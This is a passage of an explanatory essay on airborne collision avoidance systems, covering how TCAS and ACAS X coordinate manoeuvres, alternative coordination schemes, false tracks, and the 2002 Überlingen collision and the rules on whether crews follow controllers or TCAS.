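Suppose aircraft A and B are flying level at 8,010 feet on a collision course, 25 seconds from closest approach. A has the lower address. Each aircraft's computer measures its own altitude finely but receives the other's in 25-foot steps, so each receives the other's altitude as 8,000 feet. Each computer therefore places its own aircraft 10 feet above the other.

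As calculated earlier, a crew that starts on time moves its aircraft about 460 feet up or down. Each computer predicts a separation of about 470 feet from a climb and 450 feet from a descent, so both select a climb and send "do not pass above". If the exchange ended there and both crews followed their advisories, the aircraft would collide about 460 feet higher.

A's computer receives a restriction that conflicts with its climb, but keeps the climb because A has the lower address. B's computer detects the same conflict and switches to a descent. B's next message replaces "do not pass above" with "do not pass below". Kuchar and Drumm write that the lower-address aircraft keeps displaying its climb while the other changes. B's crew may therefore briefly see a climb advisory too.

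If both crews now respond on time, the aircraft pass about 920 feet apart. If one crew responds and the other does nothing, they pass about 460 feet apart, still more than the 400 feet required in the earlier example. But if B's crew flies the wrong way, climbing as promptly as A's, the separation is zero.

B gave up only 20 feet of predicted separation by reversing. This is probably typical, because two computers with nearly the same information tend to choose the same direction only if the options are almost equally good. An arbitrary tie-break in such cases reduces separation only slightly.

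### How ACAS X selects a manoeuvre

ACAS X uses the same coordination scheme as TCAS but replaces the rules that select the manoeuvre. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) allowed the airliner version as an alternative to TCAS from November 2022, with full interoperability between the two. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that American and European regulators now permit its use. A bill drafted after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac in January 2025 would press the FAA to plan for wide adoption, but it had not become law a year later.

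ACAS X models an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the present situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what comes next. For vertical advisories, five quantities define the situation: the height difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose safe horizontal separation. The model treats the other aircraft's vertical acceleration and the pilot's response delay as random, with the same chance that the pilot responds at each step.

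The designers then assign costs. A collision has a very large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. The value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which is negative when the action is penalized. P is the probability that the next situation is s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. The last term is the value of the best action a′ in s′. It can be calculated only after the later situation has been solved, so the calculation starts at the closest approach and works backwards.

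In an invented example, a collision scores −1,000 and an advisory scores −10. One step before their closest approach, two aircraft are at the same height. Doing nothing leads to a collision with probability 0.8, so its value is −800. An advisory to climb reduces the probability to 0.3, so its value is −10 − 300 = −310. Advising the climb is better, so the value of the situation is −310.

One step earlier, the aircraft is slightly above the other. If it does nothing, it has a 2% chance of drifting into the situation worth −310, and otherwise it is safe. Doing nothing is therefore worth −6.2. A climb removes practically all the danger but carries a penalty of 10. Waiting is better, because an advisory in every such case is worse overall than an occasional late one. If the designers had set the penalty for an advisory at 5 instead of 10, an immediate climb would be better. Much of the human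 judgement in ACAS X goes into choosing these penalties, which people do long before any crew meets the encounter.

Waiting also makes sense when two aircraft are at nearly the same height but some way apart, because it may soon become clear which will be higher. Katz and colleagues show this in a simplified version of the table. In the encounter at 8,010 feet, a computer that waited could base its choice on more than a rounding error, but its crew would have less time to respond. The simplified table also gives no advice in the last moments before a collision that no manoeuvre could prevent.

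The designers do these calculations on the ground for a finite grid of situations and store the values in a table. On board, ACAS X looks up the nearest entries and interpolates between them. Manufacturers can update the logic by loading a new table, whereas with TCAS they have to translate a complex set of rules into software.

The aircraft's sensors leave some doubt about the present situation, and ACAS X handles this during the lookup. Its tracking software produces a set of possible situations with a probability for each. ACAS X averages the table's values using those probabilities as weights. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below, and the table holds these invented values:

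| Action | Value if the other aircraft is above | Value if it is below | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −60 | −10 | −45 |
| Descend | −10 | −60 | −25 |
| No advisory | −50 | −50 | −50 |

ACAS X would advise a descent. The averaging is a shortcut because it treats the uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to improving the sensors' view.

Coordination is applied at the same point. If the leader has sent "do not pass below", ACAS X adds a large penalty to every descent. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the value of the descent to −1,025, so ACAS X selects the climb, which has a value of −45. It uses similar penalties to prevent descents close to the ground. The remaining actions keep their ranking when several restrictions apply at once, so an aircraft at low altitude that has been told not to climb can still select the best remaining action.

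### Left and right

Two aircraft move apart if one climbs and the other descends. Turning one left and the other right does not always separate them, because left and right depend on the direction in which each aircraft is pointing. When two aircraft meet head-on, both should turn the same way. For example, if one is flying north and the other south, turning right takes the first east and the second west. When one overtakes the other, they should turn in opposite directions.

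When two aircraft are on crossing paths, the best pair of turns depends on both speeds and on exactly where the aircraft are. If one aircraft is flying north and another approaches from its right, flying west, the northbound aircraft can turn right to pass behind the other. This works well if the westbound aircraft will reach the crossing point first, but badly if it will arrive second.

The horizontal problem therefore needs more data. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven inputs to ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. ACAS Xu uses these to select a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

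Even a coarse grid with 10 values for each of the six continuous quantities has a million points. With five possible previous advisories and five possible new ones, the table would hold 25 million values. The vertical problem has only four continuous quantities, so a grid with 10 values for each has 10,000 points. Researchers look for ways to compress the tables because each added quantity multiplies their size.

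The sensors also have to be better. The international standard allows TCAS a typical bearing error of up to 10 degrees. At a range of 5 nautical miles, a 10-degree error misplaces the other aircraft sideways by almost a nautical mile.

In ACAS Xu, the leader looks up its own turn in the first table and then looks up in a second table whether to send "do not turn left" or "do not turn right". The designers calculated the second table by solving another Markov decision process, in which the possible actions were the messages. The follower then adds the large penalty to the turn that the message rules out, as in the vertical case. The follower can infer from "do not pass above" that the leader will pass above, but a leader turning either way might send "do not turn left".

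### More than one intruder

Most encounters involve two aircraft, but an escape from one can lead towards another. TCAS coordinates with each threatening aircraft separately and selects an advisory against each as if the others were absent. In the simplified account by Katz and colleagues, if only one aircraft requires an advisory, TCAS issues it. If several require advisories in the same direction, TCAS issues the strongest, and if the directions differ, it applies further rules written by its designers. The result can be a compromise, such as "do not climb" together with "do not descend", which the FAA acknowledges may not provide the required separation from every aircraft.

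ACAS X compares the actions by their worst outcomes. For each action, it finds the value against every intruder and keeps the lowest. It then selects the action whose lowest value is highest, which is called a max-min rule. The following values are invented:

| Action | Value against first intruder | Value against second intruder | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −2 | −9 | −9 |
| Descend | −5 | −4 | −5 |
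| No action | −8 | −3 | −8 |

ACAS X would advise a descent, although the best action would be a climb against the first intruder alone and no action against the second alone. A procedure that handled each intruder separately and issued the only advisory it found would advise a climb, which is the worst action against the second intruder. TCAS might avoid this mistake because it has extra logic for multiple threats, but its designers had to foresee such cases and write rules for them.

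The max-min rule also has weaknesses. It compares actions only by their worst values, so it would select an action worth −5 against both intruders over one worth −1 against the first and −5.1 against the second. It also uses values that ACAS X calculated separately for each pair of aircraft. If two intruders are equally close on opposite sides, a turn either way may score equally badly, and the rule may select no turn.

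Agreement between pairs also has a limit, because there are only two vertical directions. Suppose aircraft A, B and C converge at the same height. A climbs and signals the others not to pass above it. B descends and signals the others not to pass below it. C has to pass below A and above B, so it stays level. With standard manoeuvres, A and B each end up about 460 feet from C. But C's safety depends on both other crews. In the encounter between two aircraft, one crew could do nothing and the aircraft would still pass safely. A fourth aircraft at the same height would need the height C already occupies, unless some aircraft climbed or descended faster than others.

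Designers therefore have to test encounters between three or more aircraft separately. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X in simulated encounters between two aircraft and between three.

### Other ways to coordinate

Machines can coordinate in several other ways, which differ mainly in how much they have to communicate and how early they have to start.

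| Scheme | What the machines communicate | How long it takes | If a message is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | One restriction on the other's choice | About 0.1 seconds, repeated every second | Each machine uses its own choice until a later message arrives |
| Joint optimisation | All their measurements | At least one full exchange and a larger calculation | The machines may calculate different plans |
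| Central controller | Positions to the centre and an instruction to each machine | Two link delays plus the time to decide | A machine continues with an old instruction or its default action |
| Right-of-way rules | Nothing | Only the time to sense and calculate | No message to lose, but the machines may judge the situation differently |
| First-filed priority | Planned routes and times | Usually settled before departure | Others cannot take the plan into account |
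| Bargaining | Offers, and often how much each outcome is worth | Usually several exchanges | No agreement, so each machine uses its default action |

In joint optimisation, the machines share all their measurements and select the pair of actions that is best overall. This can avoid the higher total penalty that results when a leader minimises only its own. Suppose climbing gives A a penalty of 4 and leaves B to descend with a penalty of 12, while descending gives A a penalty of 5 and lets B climb with a penalty of 3. If A leads, it climbs, and the total is 16. The joint optimum is for A to descend and B to climb, which reduces the total to 8.

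Global coordination is difficult because both machines have to work from the same measurements. If one measurement reaches A but not B, each may find a different optimum and carry out its half of a different plan. Katz and colleagues accept that leader-follower coordination produces worse manoeuvres in principle, but note that it is simpler, needs less computation and communication, and avoids the problems that global coordination has when uncertainty is high. Leader-follower coordination seems the right choice for the last 25 seconds before a collision.

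A central controller can give machines compatible instructions without any agreement between them, as air traffic control does, but the plan can fail if an order doesn't arrive. Suppose aircraft A receives an order to climb and aircraft B receives nothing. The plan still works if B stays level, but fails if B is still carrying out an earlier order to climb. A breakdown at the centre also affects every aircraft at once.

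Right-of-way rules let machines choose compatible actions without communicating. The international rules of the air cover the three situations in which turns are difficult to coordinate: aircraft meeting head-on both turn right, an aircraft with another converging on its right gives way, and an overtaking aircraft keeps clear. But the machines have to classify the situation in the same way. An aircraft approaching from behind counts as overtaking if it is within 70 degrees of the other aircraft's centreline. Near that limit, one computer may classify it as overtaking and the other as converging, especially if the bearing is off by 10 degrees, and they could then disagree about which aircraft should give way.

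In drone traffic management, operators commonly file their planned routes with a service provider before take-off. If two plans of equal priority overlap, the one filed first keeps its place and the later operator has to change route or time. Because conflicts are settled before take-off, people have plenty of time to object, and a drone without confirmation can safely stay on the ground. The rule rewards early filing whether or not the flight is urgent, and operators may reserve more airspace than they need. It also can't resolve conflicts that arise when wind blows a drone off its planned route.

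Bargaining can account for one party having much more at stake than the other. One well-known method, Nash bargaining, multiplies the two parties' gains relative to no agreement and selects the outcome with the largest product. Suppose two drones, A and B, want the same corridor and will each lose 10 if they cannot agree. If A goes first, A loses nothing and B loses 4, so their gains are 10 and 6 and the product is 60. If B goes first, A loses 7 and B loses nothing, so the product is only 3 × 10 = 30, and A should go first. But if B's operator programs it to claim that it would lose 9 by waiting, the first product falls to 10 and B goes first. Bargaining therefore needs a way to discourage false claims, as well as time to exchange offers.

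These schemes can work in layers. Filed plans can prevent most conflicts before departure, a controller can resolve others minutes ahead, and leader-follower coordination can handle any that remain in the last seconds. The layers need a precedence rule where they overlap, as the Überlingen collision showed.

### When the exchange fails

TCAS can coordinate only with an aircraft that has suitable equipment switched on. If the other aircraft lacks TCAS but has a transponder that reports altitude, TCAS still issues resolution advisories, but nothing prevents the other pilot from moving the same way. If the transponder does not report altitude, TCAS can issue only a traffic advisory, and if the other aircraft has no working transponder, TCAS issues nothing. A crew can also set its TCAS to give traffic advisories only. The aircraft's transponder then reports that resolution advisories are off,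 and other aircraft do not send it restrictions.

Coordinated and uncoordinated advisories look much the same in the cockpit. The crew sees "climb" in both cases and may not know whether the other crew has been told to descend.

TCAS inhibits resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, even when the equipment works. At a hearing on the Potomac collision, the FAA's programme manager for TCAS said that neither TCAS nor the airliner version of ACAS X would have issued a resolution advisory in that encounter. According to FlightGlobal, he also presented a simulation in which the army helicopter carried a prototype of the helicopter version, which gave its crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision. The crew would have had ample time to look for the airliner, but the advisory would not have coordinated the two aircraft's movements.

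Mixed versions can fail in less obvious ways. Under TCAS Version 7.0 and later, the lower-address aircraft can start a reversal if the geometry changes during a coordinated encounter, and the higher-address aircraft then follows, regardless of its own version. A lower-address aircraft with older software cannot start one, so the same mix of versions may give different protection depending on which aircraft has the lower address. The problem isn't apparent until a reversal is needed. The international standard has required all units to meet a newer specification since January 2017, so such combinations should now be rare.

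For many years, some aircraft will carry TCAS and others ACAS X, so designers have to test the two systems together. In *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar (2013) noted that research on optimised logic had until then mainly examined encounters where only one of two aircraft had a collision avoidance system. Good results in such tests don't show that two different systems will work well together.

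Lost messages are mostly harmless because TCAS makes so many attempts. If each attempt failed independently with a probability of 20%, all six would fail about once in 16,000 cycles. Failures are often not independent, however, since a broken antenna or heavy interference can block every attempt. Even without messages, the geometry often leads the two computers to choose opposite directions. Lost messages are most dangerous when the heights are almost equal, as in the encounter at 8,010 feet.

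If A's first message there fails to reach B, B's computer keeps advising a climb for another second. The delay takes about 25 feet off the final 920 if B's crew has not yet moved. If none of A's messages arrive, both crews see a climb advisory that looks normal. They may notice the problem on the traffic display, which shows the other aircraft at about the same height with an arrow for a climb. The computer with the lower address may also reverse its own advisory once it predicts too little separation.

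Two machines communicating over an unreliable link cannot both be certain that they agree, however many acknowledgements they exchange, because the last message may always have been lost. Each TCAS computer acts on the information it has instead of waiting for certainty. It also repeats its restriction every second, and receiving the same restriction twice does no harm.

False tracks are a different problem, because the link works but the data are wrong. They can arise by accident. ICAO describes false resolution advisories that TCAS sometimes generated when it switched from listening passively to querying other aircraft, a fault that regulators have ordered operators to fix. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can also create tracks of nonexistent aircraft with false radio signals, causing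 spurious or conflicting advisories. An autopilot that follows such advisories may oscillate, and crews may stop trusting the system. The parity check does not protect against forged signals, because it detects only accidental damage.

The main defence against false tracks is to compare each track with independent evidence. Receivers at several places can estimate a signal's origin from its arrival times, cameras can look for the aircraft, and software can reject tracks that no real aircraft could fly. ACAS X uses its own queries to check the positions that other aircraft broadcast before it relies on them to generate resolution advisories. Any of these checks may also reject a real aircraft, which is usually a worse mistake than accepting a false track.

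The crew's authority to decline an advisory gives limited protection against a false track. One of the FAA's grounds for declining is that the crew definitely has the other aircraft in sight, but the crew cannot see an aircraft that does not exist. Seeing no aircraft is weak evidence that the track is false, because pilots often fail to spot real traffic. The crew should therefore follow the advisory even if it suspects a false track, unless doing so would endanger the flight.

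## When a human order contradicts what the machines agreed

Two aircraft can collide even when their collision avoidance computers (TCAS) have agreed on opposite directions, because the crews fly the manoeuvres and may obey a controller instead. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at about 36,000 feet. The TCAS advisories were for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but a controller ordered the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed its advisory, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people.

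### The last minute over Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the flights from cockpit recorders, radar and radio recordings, and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. An instructor commanded the Tupolev and handled the radio, while the pilot he was supervising flew it.

| Seconds before collision | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
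|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Busy with another aircraft | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic"; the copilot is away from his seat |
| 43 | Begins an order to the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | The instructor calls for a descent before the order ends | |
| 36 | Finishes the order | The pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain begins to comply about 2 seconds later |
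| 33 | | The copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Repeats the order | The instructor acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 20 | Tells the Tupolev that the traffic is to its right, when it is to its left | | |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot points it out again | |
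| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone, at two workstations and on two radio frequencies, while his colleague rested. The company's management had tolerated this practice for years. The controller did not know that maintenance had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose system warned them of the conflict about two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to telephone him. According to the BFU, he had to order the descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly separated at a normal rate of descent, but he gave the order at 21:34:49.

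The controller's order was late, but it could still have prevented the collision. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS plan would also have worked if both crews had followed it, or even if the Tupolev had stayed level, since by the formula used earlier a prompt standard descent takes an aircraft more than 700 feet down in 36 seconds. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev descended on the controller's order while the Boeing descended on its TCAS instruction.

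The order of events probably mattered a great deal. The controller began to speak 7 seconds before TCAS issued its advisory, and the Tupolev's crew was already starting to descend when it heard "climb". The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It could not establish why the instructor stayed with the controller's order, but it suggests that he may have trusted controllers highly, doubted that an advisory entitled him to depart from an instruction, or not known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way. The last possibility would make his decision easy to understand, because a pilot who expected the other aircraft to fly straight on would think that either a climb or a descent could avoid it, and would prefer the one already under way.

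The controller's later messages made the descent seem even better. He told the crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. The crew was already below that altitude, but the Boeing had also begun to descend. In a dissent published with the German findings, Russia argued that the crew could not have followed the climb advisory because the Tupolev was already at 35,500 feet with reported traffic above it. The recorded data do not support this for the first advisory, which came at about 36,000 feet, about 20 seconds before the Tupolev passed 35,500 feet. Russia's argument does explain why the crew would have found it hard to change its mind by the time it reached the lower altitude.

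The Boeing's crew had little chance to correct the controller. The captain was flying alone until his copilot returned, and the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. The crew's report came 23 seconds after the advisory, when the controller was dealing with an Airbus on the other frequency. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision.

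A very similar conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell one Japan Airlines aircraft to descend but gave the flight number of another, a Boeing 747. The 747's crew began to descend and kept descending when TCAS advised a climb, while the other crew followed its own advisory to descend. The aircraft missed each other by roughly 135 metres after a violent last-moment manoeuvre that injured about 100 people on the 747. The controller at Überlingen chose a workable manoeuvre too late, whereas the controller in Japan gave the order to the wrong aircraft. A crew has no quick way to tell whether a controller has made either mistake.

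### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

Once the Tupolev was clearly descending, the computers could in principle have exchanged directions, telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep going down. Both aircraft carried TCAS Version 7.0, which could make such a reversal. Kuchar and Drumm list four conditions for it:

1. The computer that starts the reversal has priority, which means that its aircraft has the lower Mode S address.
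2. The computer predicts too little separation if the present advisory stays in force.
3. It predicts enough separation if the advisory is reversed.
4. The aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in height at that moment.

The BFU's list also requires 100 feet of height difference and a better predicted result in the new direction, but it omits priority and adds two time limits. A reversal could not come within 9 seconds of the first advisory or within 4 seconds of the predicted collision. The lists are compatible, and each is probably a simplification. At Überlingen, the time limits left a period of 23 seconds in which a reversal could have occurred.

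The Tupolev had the lower address, so its computer had to start the reversal. That computer assumed that the crew would follow its climb advisory. On this assumption, the predicted separation was adequate until the last few seconds, and the second condition was not met.

The recorded descent rates give an idea of how large the error was. With 22 seconds left, the Tupolev was descending at 1,871 feet per minute and the Boeing at 1,462. If the aircraft start at equal heights, a computer that assumes the Tupolev's crew will now fly the standard climb, after the usual pause, predicts that the Tupolev will pass about 600 feet above the Boeing. A computer that assumes both aircraft will keep descending at their current rates predicts that the Tupolev will pass only about 150 feet below. The actual software is more elaborate, but it also falsely assumed a climb, even though the Tupolev's computer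 had a measurement of its own aircraft's descent.

If the Boeing had had the lower address, its computer would have met the first three conditions. Its crew was complying, so the computer's prediction of the Boeing's own path was realistic and showed that a collision was still likely. But Kuchar and Drumm found that the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically throughout, so the fourth condition would still have blocked the reversal.

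The designers set that condition because, when two aircraft are crossing in height, a small measurement error can make the lower one appear to be the higher, and a reversal may then send each towards the other. TCAS also measures changes of vertical speed with some delay. In many encounters a reversal reduces separation, and frequent reversals would make crews trust the advice less. The rule was therefore sensible for aircraft that pass through the same height briefly, but it failed when two aircraft descended at about the same height for half a minute, which engineers call a vertical chase.

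### What version 7.1 changed

After the accident, researchers funded by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, proposed two changes, which became part of version 7.1 of TCAS. The computer now checks whether its own aircraft's recent vertical movement is compatible with the advisory and, if not, bases its predictions on the aircraft's current vertical speed. It can also reverse an advisory in a vertical chase when the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in height. According to Kuchar and Drumm, the two changes together would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

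Whether this would have prevented the collision depends on when the reversal came. If it had come with 22 seconds left, with both aircraft at the same height, they would have passed about 1,000 feet apart. This assumes that the Tupolev continued its recorded descent and that the Boeing's captain responded in 2.5 seconds with a pull-up of 0.35 g, followed by a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. With 12 seconds left, the Boeing was descending much faster and would have needed longer to start climbing, so the same response would have separated the aircraft by only about 400 feet.

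Reversing early is also risky, because a crew that appears to be disobeying may only be slow. The standard response takes about 8 seconds to reach the required speed from level flight, so a computer that reversed after 4 seconds would change the order for many crews that were about to comply. Preventing this may be one purpose of the 9-second limit. Even later, a crew can start to comply just as the computer reverses its order. The Tupolev's pilot pulled the control column back for a few seconds, beginning 6 seconds after the climb advisory. The BFU thinks he was adjusting his descent, but it considers a late response to TCAS possible. If a pilot in this position starts to climb as his computer switches to "descend", the other aircraft will receive a new order to climb as well.

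The revised logic works better when a crew consistently disobeys than when it hesitates. It reduces the harm from disobedience but doesn't make disobedience safe, because the aircraft have already lost time and height before the computer detects it.

European researchers identified ten events, including the Überlingen collision, in which one aircraft flew opposite to its advisory, the collision avoidance system did not reverse the advisories, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Kuchar and Drumm report Eurocontrol's estimate that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision about once every four years. The estimate was extrapolated from very few events, but it was high enough to justify changing the software.

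A vertical chase, in which both aircraft climb or both descend, can also happen without a controller's involvement. In April 2005, radar near Boston recorded an aircraft whose crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend while another aircraft, without TCAS, also descended. The second aircraft's pilot had presumably seen the danger and was trying to avoid it. TCAS reversed its advisory only as the aircraft passed each other, 0.3 nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically.

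### Which instruction takes precedence

In 2002, no binding document clearly stated what the Tupolev's crew should do when a controller and TCAS disagreed. The flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described the controller's instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to a climb advisory under recommendations. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. A leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities advised pilots to follow TCAS in such cases, but neither aircraft came from a member state.

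The international procedures required controllers to stop directing an aircraft's flight path once its pilot reported a manoeuvre in response to an advisory. The rule applied only after that report, which at Überlingen came too late and went unheard. The procedures also left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow advisories whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after them, unless this was too dangerous. International procedures now require crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbid them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The timing matters because a crew that has already started a manoeuvre may treat the first instruction as settled and the second as an interruption, as the Tupolev's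 crew apparently did.

A rule that put controllers above TCAS would not work as well as the present one, even if every crew followed it, because a controller can speak to only one aircraft at a time on a frequency and may never speak to the other. At Überlingen, the controller gave the Boeing no order. If both crews had followed such a rule, the Tupolev would have descended on the controller's order, the Boeing would have descended on its TCAS advisory, and the two would still have collided. Under the present rule, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

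TCAS also has more recent information in the last seconds before a possible collision. It updates its track of the other aircraft every second, whereas the controller at Überlingen had a picture up to 12 seconds old. In 12 seconds, an aircraft descending at 2,400 feet per minute loses 480 feet. A controller may know about a third aircraft that TCAS does not yet treat as a threat, and a rule that favours TCAS gives up some of that knowledge. This seems reasonable when a collision is perhaps 30 seconds away and the third aircraft is farther off, particularly as TCAS can issue new advice if that aircraft becomes a threat.

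### Does the crew still have final authority?

The rule that a pilot must follow TCAS even against a human order appears to conflict with the FAA's statement that TCAS does not diminish the pilot's basic authority. A pilot bound by that rule does not seem to have the final say.

The rule removes part of the conflict by taking power from the controller. It ranks the machine's advisory above the controller's instructions but does not by itself put the machine above the crew, which can still decline the advisory if it has adequate grounds.

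This answer is incomplete, because the crew must also follow the advisory and may not simply choose another manoeuvre. The BFU saw this as a contradiction. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that in this situation the pilot has no better basis for deciding than TCAS. It therefore criticised the 2002 procedures for leaving pilots a freedom that was incompatible with the design of TCAS.

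The two positions can be reconciled by separating the power to stop a manoeuvre from the power to replace it. A crew with good grounds may decline to climb, but it may not descend instead, except to escape a more immediate danger. German guidance published in 2000 already instructed crews that decided not to follow an advisory never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, since the other crew is relying on the agreed plan. As in the earlier encounter at 8,010 feet, refusing to move reduces the safety margin, but an opposite manoeuvre can eliminate it.

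The FAA's statement and the rule are therefore consistent, but only if "authority" means the right to depart from an advisory for a sufficient reason. If it means the right to choose any manoeuvre the pilot thinks best, they conflict, and the rule should prevail.

One of the two main grounds on which a crew can refuse a TCAS advisory is that following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall or flying it into the ground. The BFU notes that warnings about the ground, a stall or wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) take priority over TCAS. A crew that hears "descend" from TCAS and then a ground warning should therefore pull up. This exception is easy to defend because the danger is immediate and TCAS has limited information about it.

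The FAA's other ground for refusal, a definite sighting of the other aircraft, is more doubtful. The wording the BFU recommended for pilots in 2004 omits it and allows an exception only for the safety of the aircraft. Both crews at Überlingen saw the other aircraft, but neither recognised in time that they were going to collide. The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing from about 10 nautical miles away, and the Boeing's copilot remarked on the Tupolev 9 seconds after the advisory.

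This failure is understandable, because a pilot at night and at high altitude has almost nothing against which to judge the distance or height of a light. An aircraft on a collision course also stays in nearly the same place in the window, without the sideways movement that normally attracts attention, and grows noticeably larger only at the end. The two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots (365 metres a second), so a pilot who noticed the growth 5 seconds before impact would have been 1.8 kilometres from the other aircraft. "In sight" should therefore mean that the crew can judge where the other aircraft is going, which is plausible on a clear day near an airport but much less so in the dark at 36,000 feet.

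### How often crews follow the advice

Crews do not always follow TCAS advisories. Kuchar and Drumm report how crews around Boston responded to climb advisories between June 2005 and January 2006. A ground radar collected the reports that aircraft transmit when TCAS issues an advisory, and researchers compared each report with the aircraft's vertical speed before and during the advisory. In 13% of cases, the crew met the assumptions built into TCAS by responding within 5 seconds and reaching a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. In 63%, the crew moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and in 24% it moved in the opposite direction.

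The 13% comes from a strict test that measured the delay until the vertical speed had changed by 400 feet per minute. A crew that pulled up at 0.25 g after exactly 5 seconds would reach that change about 0.8 seconds later and count as late. Many of the responses in the middle group may therefore have been nearly good enough. The 24% is more worrying, but it includes crews that could see the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary.

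Boston was also unusual, so its percentages cannot represent all flying. Its radar recorded 1,725 advisories of all kinds in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours, typically about ten times the rate in European airspace near airports. In good weather, American controllers often let crews keep clear of other aircraft by eye, so many advisories concern situations the crews already understand. Those crews have more reason to refuse an advisory than crews who hear one in cloud or in mid-ocean.

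Eurocontrol later studied about nine million flight hours and found that crews followed 38% of advisories. The difference between this and Boston's 13% does not show that compliance tripled, because the Boston figure covers only advisories to climb, in airspace with a great deal of visual separation, and counts only responses that were both prompt and strong enough. Still, in both studies, fewer than half of the responses were what the designers intended.

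Researchers count different things as "opposite" responses, so these figures need the same care. The 24% from Boston is a share of all climb advisories and includes harmless cases. The ten European events mentioned earlier all ended in a collision or a near miss without a reversal. In Boston, the same laboratory searched from mid-2004 for encounters in which a reversal should have come earlier, and found only two. Crews thus moved the wrong way quite often, but this rarely brought two aircraft dangerously close.

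The category may also combine different kinds of behaviour. When TCAS advises a climb, a crew descending to a runway may continue down, while a crew in level flight may start to descend. Both movements are in the wrong direction for the other aircraft, and the wording that the BFU recommended in 2004 would forbid both. But they call for different remedies, because the first crew may have decided that the alert was a nuisance, while the second may have misunderstood it or obeyed a controller. A useful study would report separately on crews that did nothing, crews that continued an existing movement, and crews that began a new one in the wrong direction.

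### Why crews refuse, and when they are right

Radar shows what a crew did but not why. Surveys, such as one of 3,800 pilots, can collect the reasons, but they depend on pilots remembering and admitting that they disregarded an advisory. The most obvious reason is that the crew can see the other aircraft, as Kuchar and Drumm believe happened in some of the opposite responses around Boston. The TCAS manufacturer's guide mentions others, including reluctance to depart from a clearance and fear of later scrutiny by the authorities. A pilot who leaves an assigned altitude has to explain it, and with only a few seconds to decide, may give more weight to that inconvenience than to the risk of a collision.

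Gaps in training can also contribute. The Tupolev's pilots had taken courses on TCAS and passed a test, but they had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but not with a controller who contradicted TCAS, so neither crew had trained for the disagreement that led to the fatal collision.

Rank within the cockpit also affected the decision. The crew had the final say, but the Tupolev's copilot, who was right about the climb advisory, had no effective way to change the crew's decision. He had no official duties on the flight and sat behind the other pilots. He drew attention to the advisory twice, and the BFU thinks he probably understood its importance, but he did not press the point and the instructor did not reconsider.

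The rule alone does not remove these pressures. On 10 June 2011, near Fribourg in Switzerland, a controller's error put a Germanwings Airbus and a small Hahn Air business jet on conflicting paths. TCAS advised the business jet to climb. While that advisory was in force, the controller cleared the jet to descend, and its crew did so, against company procedures. The aircraft passed about 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically, and neither crew saw the other. The investigators found no explanation for the crew's decision. Unlike at Überlingen, the order came after the advisory and the rule on precedence was well established, so neither an earlier commitment to the controller's order nor an ambiguous rule can explain the decision.

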